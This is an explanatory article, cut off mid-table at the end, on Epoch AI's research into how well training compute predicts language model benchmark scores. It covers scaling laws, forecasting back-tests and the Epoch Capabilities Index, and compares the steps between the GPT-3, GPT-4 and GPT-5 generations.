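# Epoch AI on how predictable language model benchmark performance is

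## What it means for capability to follow compute

Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on how companies train AI models and what those models can do. It maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models, and in November 2024 it opened a hub for its own tests of leading systems (Epoch AI, 2024). Since 2023, its researchers have asked whether the test scores of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rise smoothly with the amount of computation used to train them. They have also tried to measure the steps between generations of OpenAI's GPT series, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025.

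Observers disagree about how large those steps are. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called that model "a small step for intelligence", noting that it failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles and that its gain on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was in line with the trend. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* rejected the claim that progress was stalling. Assessments of the next generation also differed. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), while Epoch's Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it at 166 on the institute's capability index, four points above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this disagreement is about baselines, since the same gain can look very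 large for the time it took but ordinary for the compute used.

### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an interview with Epoch's director, the host explains that one FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers.

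A simple rule gives a good estimate of training compute for most language models. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. The total is six operations per parameter per token, which is the rule in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *GPT-4 Predictions* quotes almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³, from Epoch's data.

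OpenAI did not publish these details for GPT-4, so Epoch estimated its training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak achieved in real training runs (typically 30 to 50%). According to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the run used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second. At a third of that speed, the run comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch's central estimate.

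Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 1.95 to 14.2%. Lower is better. Loss falls with scale along a regular curve, and a formula for that curve is a scaling law. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model named Chinchilla:

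L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by finite data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

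Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For GPT-3, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.06, a data penalty of 0.25 and a loss of 2.00, so too little data raised the loss far more than too few parameters did. A model with 25 billion parameters trained on 2.1 trillion tokens would use the same compute and reach a loss of 1.95. Predicting the loss from compute therefore requires knowing how the developer divided it between size and data.

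Few users care about loss as such, but they do care whether a model can answer questions or write working code. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems from a collection of school competition mathematics. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Before GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and o4-mini had reached 99% on the programming test HumanEval. Epoch AI concluded that saturation makes it difficult to compare GPT-3, GPT-4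 and GPT-5 directly, because most tests on which GPT-3 scored high enough to be worth reporting had little room left for GPT-5 to show a gain.

### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "capability follows compute" can mean any of the following:

- Loss is predictable from scale.
- Benchmark scores are predictable from scale.
- Progress over calendar time is steady.

The evidence of predictability is strongest for loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says that loss improves smoothly and predictably with more compute, and that the same is true "to a lesser extent" of performance on actual tasks.

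A model's loss does not directly tell us its benchmark score, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas a benchmark samples one narrow kind and usually marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 3%, and at 90% it solves 35%. Accuracy per step rises by 20 points each time, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Even someone who knew a future model's loss exactly would therefore need a second curve, from loss to score, which the scaling law does not provide. David Owen set out to fit that curve in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023).

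*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that model families vary in how efficiently they convert training compute into capability. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore score quite differently, and a curve that fits one family well may predict another's scores poorly.

Even if scores depended exactly on compute, progress over time could still be jerky, because it would depend on when developers chose to use more compute. If a company waited three years and then trained a model with 70 times as much, scores plotted by date would rise suddenly.

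Recently, capability has grown faster than expected from training compute alone. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than about three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Growth in the leading models' training compute is unlikely to explain that acceleration. Better methods can raise scores with little extra compute, and they don't arrive on a fixed schedule.

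### Smooth does not mean predictable in advance

Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling, so researchers usually describe them with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes this shape as slow growth at low compute, a sharp rise in the middle, and then saturation. Although the curve is smooth, a forecaster who has data only from the flat lower part can be badly wrong about where the sharp rise begins.

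A small invented example makes the problem concrete. Take a test of 200 questions with free-form answers, so that guessing earns nothing, and let x be the power of ten of the training compute (x = 23 for 10²³ FLOP). The expected score in per cent is

100 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where m is the midpoint, at which the score reaches 50%, and k is the steepness. One possible curve has k = 2 and m = 25. Another is gentler and later, with k = 1.5 and m = 26.

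| Training compute (FLOP) | Score if k = 2, m = 25 | Score if k = 1.5, m = 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 10²² | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10²³ | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 12% | 5% |
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 18% |
| 10²⁶ | 88% | 50% |

With data only up to 10²³ FLOP, the largest model answers about four questions correctly on one curve and about two on the other. Chance alone can move the count by a question or two either way, so the data fit both curves. At 10²⁵ FLOP, 100 times more compute, the score is 50% on one curve and 18% on the other. Curves are even harder to tell apart early on multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing yields about 50 correct answers out of 200, give or take six, so a real gain of two or three questions is hard to distinguish from chance.

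Adding a data point at 10²⁴ FLOP would usually distinguish the curves, because they predict about 24 and 9 correct answers there, a difference that noise would rarely produce. Epoch AI likewise concludes from real benchmarks that prediction requires some progress to have happened already. The ceiling is also hard to predict early, because scores near the floor give almost no information about whether a curve will level off at 60% or at 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* excludes roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours of training from its fits because they are more stable without it.

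Flat early scores on one benchmark are uninformative, but a forecaster may have other evidence. Ruan found that several abilities that seem to emerge abruptly follow smooth sigmoids and can be predicted from small models. The method rates each model on a few general capabilities rather than relying on compute alone, so a weak model's results can still help predict performance on a hard task where it scores close to nothing.

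### A jump in time and a departure from the compute trend

GPT-4 is the usual example of a leap in capability. It held first place on Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Part of the impression of a leap comes from release schedules, because the same total gain looks more gradual when it is spread across a dozen models than when it arrives in one.

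Whether GPT-4 departed from the compute trend is a separate question, and answering it requires estimating how much compute each generation used. Epoch's estimates are as follows.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Range of the estimate | Increase over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | | about 160-fold |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ (90% interval) | about 70-fold |
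| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | about 3-fold |

If models gained exactly 10 points on a capability scale for every tenfold increase in training compute, GPT-3 would score 22 points above GPT-2, GPT-4 18 points above GPT-3, and GPT-5 only 5 points above GPT-4. GPT-4's large gain would lie exactly on the trend. The uncertainty interval for GPT-4 allows for 26 to 140 times GPT-3's compute, or a gain of 14 to 22 points on this scale. Only a gain clearly above that range would show that GPT-4 broke the trend.

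GPT-5 used about three times GPT-4's compute, so even a moderately large gain on benchmarks would put it above the earlier trend between compute and performance. OpenAI had previously scaled up compute by around 100 times per generation, but doing so again was hardly feasible. Transformer calculated that it would take 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for months, and Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in total. OpenAI focused instead on post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques, the ones behind reasoning models, could let a model match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute.

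The reverse is also possible. If methods improve a little every month and developers release models often, each model can score slightly above the previous compute curve while the trend over time looks perfectly even. A chart of scores against dates would not show that anything besides compute had contributed.

All of these figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that precede it. Epoch thinks GPT-5 likely took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was very likely smaller. Compute is also harder to count when one model generates training data for another.

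Some compute estimates also risk making the analysis circular. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus. In Epoch's checks, such estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model whose compute was inferred from its scores will naturally appear to follow the trend, so Epoch advises analysts to exclude these estimates when they study how scores depend on compute. GPT-4's estimate is rough but still usable for the comparison, because it comes from reports about hardware and training time.

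## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

David Owen's June 2023 study for Epoch AI tested whether past models' benchmark scores follow training compute. The study covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The scores come from MMLU and from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks.

### From size and data to a predicted score

Owen first estimates each model's loss by putting its parameter count and number of training tokens into a scaling law. Owen then converts that loss into scaled compute, the smallest amount of training compute that would reach the same loss if divided optimally between model size and data.

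GPT-3 shows why the conversion matters. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the best split is the one at which 1% more parameters and 1% more data would lower the loss equally. In the notation of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, this means

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

For GPT-3, which had too little data for its size, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.07. Training a model with about 15 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach GPT-3's loss of 2.00 with the least compute, about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a third of what OpenAI used. The opposite imbalance is now common because developers train small models on far more data than the optimum to make them cheaper to run. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Owen's measure instead of raw compute.

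Owen then fits a sigmoid to the scores as a function of scaled compute. The curves have few parameters because a typical task has only tens of data points. For the back-test, Owen sets aside the models with the most scaled compute, fits the curve to the rest, and measures how far its predictions are from the actual scores of the models set aside.

For scores averaged over a whole benchmark, predictions one order of magnitude of compute ahead missed by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew gradually with longer extrapolations. A forecast that misses by 6 points is still useful where the sigmoid is steep, because ten times the compute can add 30 or 40 points there, but near the floor or the ceiling the whole gain may be smaller than the error.

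### Whole benchmarks and single tasks

Performance on individual tasks was much less predictable. Owen could predict over half of them with an error below 10%, but the error was far larger for some. The fits still did clearly better than chance and better than a baseline that used each task's average score.

The worst errors tended to come from tasks with multiple-choice scoring. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* offers an explanation: a forecaster has to predict how much probability a model will give to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model picks the option it rates highest and gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It earns the point if three wrong options get 20% each, but loses it if one of them gets 45%.

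Averages are easier to predict partly because different tasks see sudden jumps at different levels of compute. If 20 tasks each jump from 0 to 100% at a different point, the average rises only 5 points at a time. Averaging also reduces noise. On a task with 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% typically scores about 5 points above or below that, while its average over 20 such tasks is off by about 1 point. Errors that all tasks share do not cancel, so a model that is weak for its compute will also have a lower average than predicted. Someone who correctly forecasts an average of 60% still can't tell which tasks the model will solve.

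Earlier analyses had found little or no predictability. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 blog post, compared how much models improved on individual tasks with each increase in size. When DeepMind's Gopher improved quickly on a task between a small version and the one with 7 billion parameters, it was no more likely to improve quickly on that task between 7 billion and 280 billion. Across three sizes of Google's PaLM, the gain from the smallest to the middle size explained only 4% of the variation in the gain from the middle to the largest.

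Owen replies that such analyses looked at too few models, and that a longer series shows significant but imperfect predictability. The shape of a sigmoid helps explain the difference. A task whose score has just jumped may have little room left to improve, and one whose score has stayed flat may be about to rise, so the last gain can be a poor guide to the next even when every task follows a smooth curve.

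Commenters on the post also blamed noise, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. The post's author objected that noise alone would produce a negative correlation between the two gains, because a lucky result for the middle model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. One commenter answered that a zero correlation might then mean that a real trend was offsetting the noise. This seems right, and it makes the zero correlation much weaker evidence of unpredictability than it first appears.

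### The forecast for BIG-Bench

Owen also extrapolated beyond the data. If trends continued, models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, the study's figure for human-level performance, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. Owen estimated about a 90% chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some well-known later models fall below the central figure. GPT-4 is well below that figure because its training took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and scaled compute can never exceed actual compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

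Smaller models allow a rough check of Owen's forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates, for each level of compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained open models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Reaching Owen's forecast would then require a gain of only ten points from a sixtyfold increase in compute, so the forecast looks attainable and may even have been too cautious.

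However, the 70% describes the best models after fine-tuning, while Owen's curve runs through the middle of the data. The curve also uses raw compute and a public leaderboard's standard prompts, and changing the prompt or answer format can shift scores considerably. Any agreement between the two figures would therefore partly reflect better fine-tuning since 2023.

### Compute trends on harder tests

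Epoch later repeated the analysis with benchmarks it ran itself, which avoids mixing scores that different developers obtained in different ways. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Some did worse than guessing because they couldn't handle the question format. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, scored 6%, while guessing would give 25%. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the rise was about 17 points, with much more scatter.

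These trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them. The omission matters a lot. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on GPQA Diamond in July 2024, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% that September. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, reaching 70% would have taken almost 40 times Llama's compute, or more than 20 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

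The trends are also unreliable for comparing two particular models, as some of Epoch's results show.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 45% |

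Llama 3.1 405B used 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4. The GPQA trend therefore predicts a gap of 12 × log₁₀(1.8), or about 3 points, but the actual gap was 18. Even if GPT-4's compute was at the bottom of Epoch's range, 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the trend predicts a gap of only 8 points. Measurement noise doesn't explain the difference either, since Epoch gives a standard deviation of about 3 points for each score. For compute alone to account for 18 points, Llama would have needed about 32 times as much as GPT-4.

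Llama 3.1 came out 13 months later, and algorithmic progress probably accounts for much of the difference. Scores can rise quickly without more compute. Epoch gives Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B the same compute estimate, but Llama 3.1 70B, released three months later, scored 17 points higher on MATH Level 5. Epoch used slightly different sampling settings for the two models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

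Training compute predicts benchmark scores more accurately within one generation of a model family. Between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, the trends predict gains of 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 12 on MATH Level 5. The actual gain was 6 points on both.

### Replacing compute with measured ability

Ruan's method allows for differences between model families by separating two relationships. The relationship between compute and a few general capabilities is specific to each family, while the relationship between those capabilities and the score on a given task is the same for all families.

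To find the capabilities, Ruan took the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and looked for weighted averages that captured most of the variation. One average, a measure of general capability, captured nearly 80%, and three captured about 97%. Within each family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the rate differed greatly between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised general capability by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and only 0.13 in its OPT family.

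Ruan then compared two ways of predicting scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that models had seemed to master abruptly, one using raw compute and the other using capabilities. Both were fitted to weaker models and tested on stronger ones. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

| Task | Predicting from compute | Predicting from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
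| Persian question answering | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan also registered predictions before the release of Llama 3.1 405B and other new models, and they held up well. But measuring a model's capabilities this way requires testing it on other benchmarks first. The method can predict a model's score on a hard benchmark from its scores on easier ones, but for a model nobody has trained yet, a forecaster still needs to guess how efficiently its family will use compute. Pimpale and colleagues add that reusing an existing family's efficiency would miss later algorithmic advances and make forecasts too low.

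Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method started from either scaled compute or release date. Some predicted the score directly, and others went through an intermediate measure, which was either Ruan's general capability or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers repeatedly fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, counting only those that set a new high for their date or compute. These are the typical errors in percentage points:

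| Intermediate measure | Starting from scaled compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting methods start from release date. This is a crude input, but Pimpale and colleagues suggest that it reflects improved methods as well as growing compute. It is also easier to obtain, because developers no longer disclose training compute for most leading models.

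The case against compute is weaker than this ranking suggests. When the methods predicted scores directly, compute did slightly better than release date. In a separate test on all the models, including those that set no records, scaled compute had a typical error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date. That makes sense, because a small model and a large one may come out on the same day. The samples were small, and some test periods covered only two months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

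### How far scaling laws for tasks can be trusted

Later work on downstream scaling laws, which predict task scores instead of loss, has produced mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On others, scores fell, went up and down, or followed no trend as models improved.

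This figure is not directly comparable with Owen's finding that over half of tasks were predictable to within 10%. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed sudden S-shaped rises as irregular. A sigmoid might fit some of these, but no rising curve can fit a task on which better models do worse.

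They also found that the same task can look regular in one set of experiments and erratic in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices, among other differences. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend appeared over a wider range, which supports Owen's point about analyses of few models.

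Predictions are much better when one team controls the whole training recipe. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They described accuracy Q as a function of compute C with a simple law:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here A and α are constants for each benchmark, and for multiple-choice tests Q is the accuracy above chance. The formula was fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

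Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting accuracy directly from compute also works better than two-step methods, where errors from each step add up. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-step method to predict individual task scores from a series of small models. The 2-point error is lower than Owen's 6 points partly because the problem was easier. The models shared one training recipe, the predictions extrapolated less than one order of magnitude, and the fits excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance.

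Training data seems to be an especially important part of the recipe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have matching capabilities if they were trained on the same data, even if they differ in size and architecture. Models from different companies are rarely trained on the same data.

Across many training recipes, the upper limit of performance at a given level of compute may be more stable than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fitted curves to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, newer models kept exceeding the old limit at the same compute, consistent with the scatter Epoch saw on that test. The periods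 were mostly three months long, and the check covered only levels of compute already in the data. It therefore shows stability over time but does not test extrapolation to larger models.

Other researchers have looked for better inputs than compute or loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for sigmoid fits.

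*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each successive token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict steps in a correct solution, so this measure is informative even when the benchmark score is near zero. Among 18 reasoning models, the ranking by this measure had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking by score on hard reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for the ranking by loss on ordinary web text. In extrapolations over an 18-fold increase in compute during training, forecasts using the measure had roughly half the error of those based on loss or compute.

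Both methods require a model that is at least partly trained. Until someone starts training a model with ten times more compute, forecasters have to rely on rougher extrapolations like Owen's to predict its performance.

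## Measuring the size of a jump between model generations

GPT-5's release in August 2025 started a dispute over whether it was a smaller step than GPT-4 had been. It clearly looks smaller on MMLU, where scores rose 42 points from GPT-3 (44%) to GPT-4 (86%) and only a few more points with GPT-5. But GPT-4's score left room for a gain of at most 14 points, and o3 had already gained half of those.

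### Comparing each generation on the tests of its day

Epoch AI tried to avoid saturation by using different benchmarks for each pair of models. It looked for tests that were widely cited in AI at the time and that the older model struggled with. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both showed large gains over their predecessors on these tests.

GPT-5 was tested on OTIS Mock AIME, among other benchmarks, which is a practice version of an American school mathematics competition. Epoch AI had no score for the original GPT-4, so it used an April 2024 update, which makes the measured gain a lower bound. In Epoch's later data, the original GPT-4 scores 1%, the update 7% and GPT-5 91%. The 90-point gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 is more than twice what GPT-4 gained on MMLU.

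That doesn't make GPT-5 the bigger leap. A test that the older model struggled with always leaves room for a large gain, so this method can show that both steps were large but is poor at ranking them. Epoch called the choice of benchmarks subjective and warned that raw percentage points are an imperfect measure, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

Time horizons avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates these horizons. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* are 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second gap between releases was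 shorter, so the time horizon doubled about every six months in both periods.

The estimates are too rough to say which increase was larger, since the estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 67 to 271 minutes. Still, the two increases are similar in size, even though training compute grew about 70-fold in the first period and only about threefold in the second.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

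METR's tasks are mostly software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. It combines many benchmarks on a single scale, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those rated, funded their study and employs two of its five authors.

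The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same kind of sigmoid that Owen fitted, with capability in place of compute. Its midpoint is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its steepness.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, rises 47 points, from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it rises 20 points, from 39% to 59%.

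The curve also gives more weight to gains near the ceiling. Going from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as much added capability as going from 50% to 55%. On MMLU, o3's 7-point lead over GPT-4 is a sixth of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 in raw points, but nearly a third on the logistic curve after a correction for guessing.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME must be much harder. A score of 1% is too low to show precisely how much harder, but results from other models and from benchmarks of intermediate difficulty help to estimate the difference. A chain of such overlaps connects Llama 2 7B, which scored 17% on GSM8K, with GPT-5, even if the two models have no test in common.

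The scale needs a fixed position and a fixed unit, because the scores alone do not determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

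According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks and rates 264 models. Epoch first rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also adjusts for known errors in the tests. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had a 43% error rate on its three easier tiers, so Epoch counts the highest achievable score there as 100%.

### The change to a Bayesian model

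Epoch originally chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared prediction errors, and estimated the uncertainty separately by repeating the fit on resampled data. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between language models.

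The new statistical model allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise near the floor and the ceiling. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, they vary by 6 points at 90% and by 2 points at 99%. A language model's ECI is now the average of its distribution, and Epoch reports a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

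Comparing two AI models directly matters because overlapping ranges can mislead. If the estimate of one benchmark's difficulty is off, the estimates for all the AI models that took it shift together, so the gap between two of them may be known much more precisely than either value. Each random draw from the Bayesian model contains a value for every AI model, so one can count how often one AI model's value is higher than another's.

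The revision also introduced a weakness. The noise distribution cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results depend on this choice. The shape of the curve makes that plausible, since with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99% puts a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 99.9% puts it 33 points above. A model's other scores and the allowance for noise will usually reduce the effect.

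### The GPT series on the index

Epoch AI has published two sets of values that cover several GPT generations, both from before the Bayesian revision. The older set includes models from before 2023, which the standard index leaves out because they have too few scores. The newer set uses data from September 2026. Ranges are in brackets.

| Model | Release | Older set | Newer set |
|---|---|---|---|
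| InstructGPT 175B | January 2022 | 104.6 (80–112) | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 (104–122) | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (115–133) | 126.2 (121–130) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 (131–139) | 137.6 (135–139) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150 (fixed) |

GPT-4 scores about 7 points higher than GPT-3.5, which came out a year earlier. The pace before 2024 was about 8 points a year, so GPT-4 doesn't stand out as a sudden leap over GPT-3.5. The evidence is weak, though, because the two models' ranges overlap widely. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 also scores 4 points lower than the March version, which is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

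GPT-3 is missing, and the closest substitute is InstructGPT 175B, a version that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4 is 21 points above InstructGPT, and GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4. On these central estimates, the two steps are about the same size, as they are on METR's measure. But InstructGPT's range is 32 points wide, so the earlier step could have been anywhere from about 14 to 46 points even if GPT-4's value were exact. In the newer data, GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 20 to 29 points.

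Ho and colleagues suggest using the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, since many people have used both models. OpenAI's o1-mini is half a step above GPT-4. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026. That score puts it roughly one step above GPT-5.

### How much of GPT-5's gain came from training compute

Ho and colleagues also relate capability to training compute F:

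C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's families, since models in the same family share a training recipe. They got 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, an average of 0.168.

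On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a difference of 1.05. Epoch's central estimates put GPT-5's training compute at 3.1 times GPT-4's. The natural logarithm of 3.1 is about 1.13, and multiplying it by 0.168 gives 0.19, so compute would explain about 18% of the gain. Epoch has not published this result, which is calculated from its figures and depends on k.

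| Value of k | Gain explained by GPT-5's extra compute | Share of the total gain | Increase in compute needed to explain all of it |
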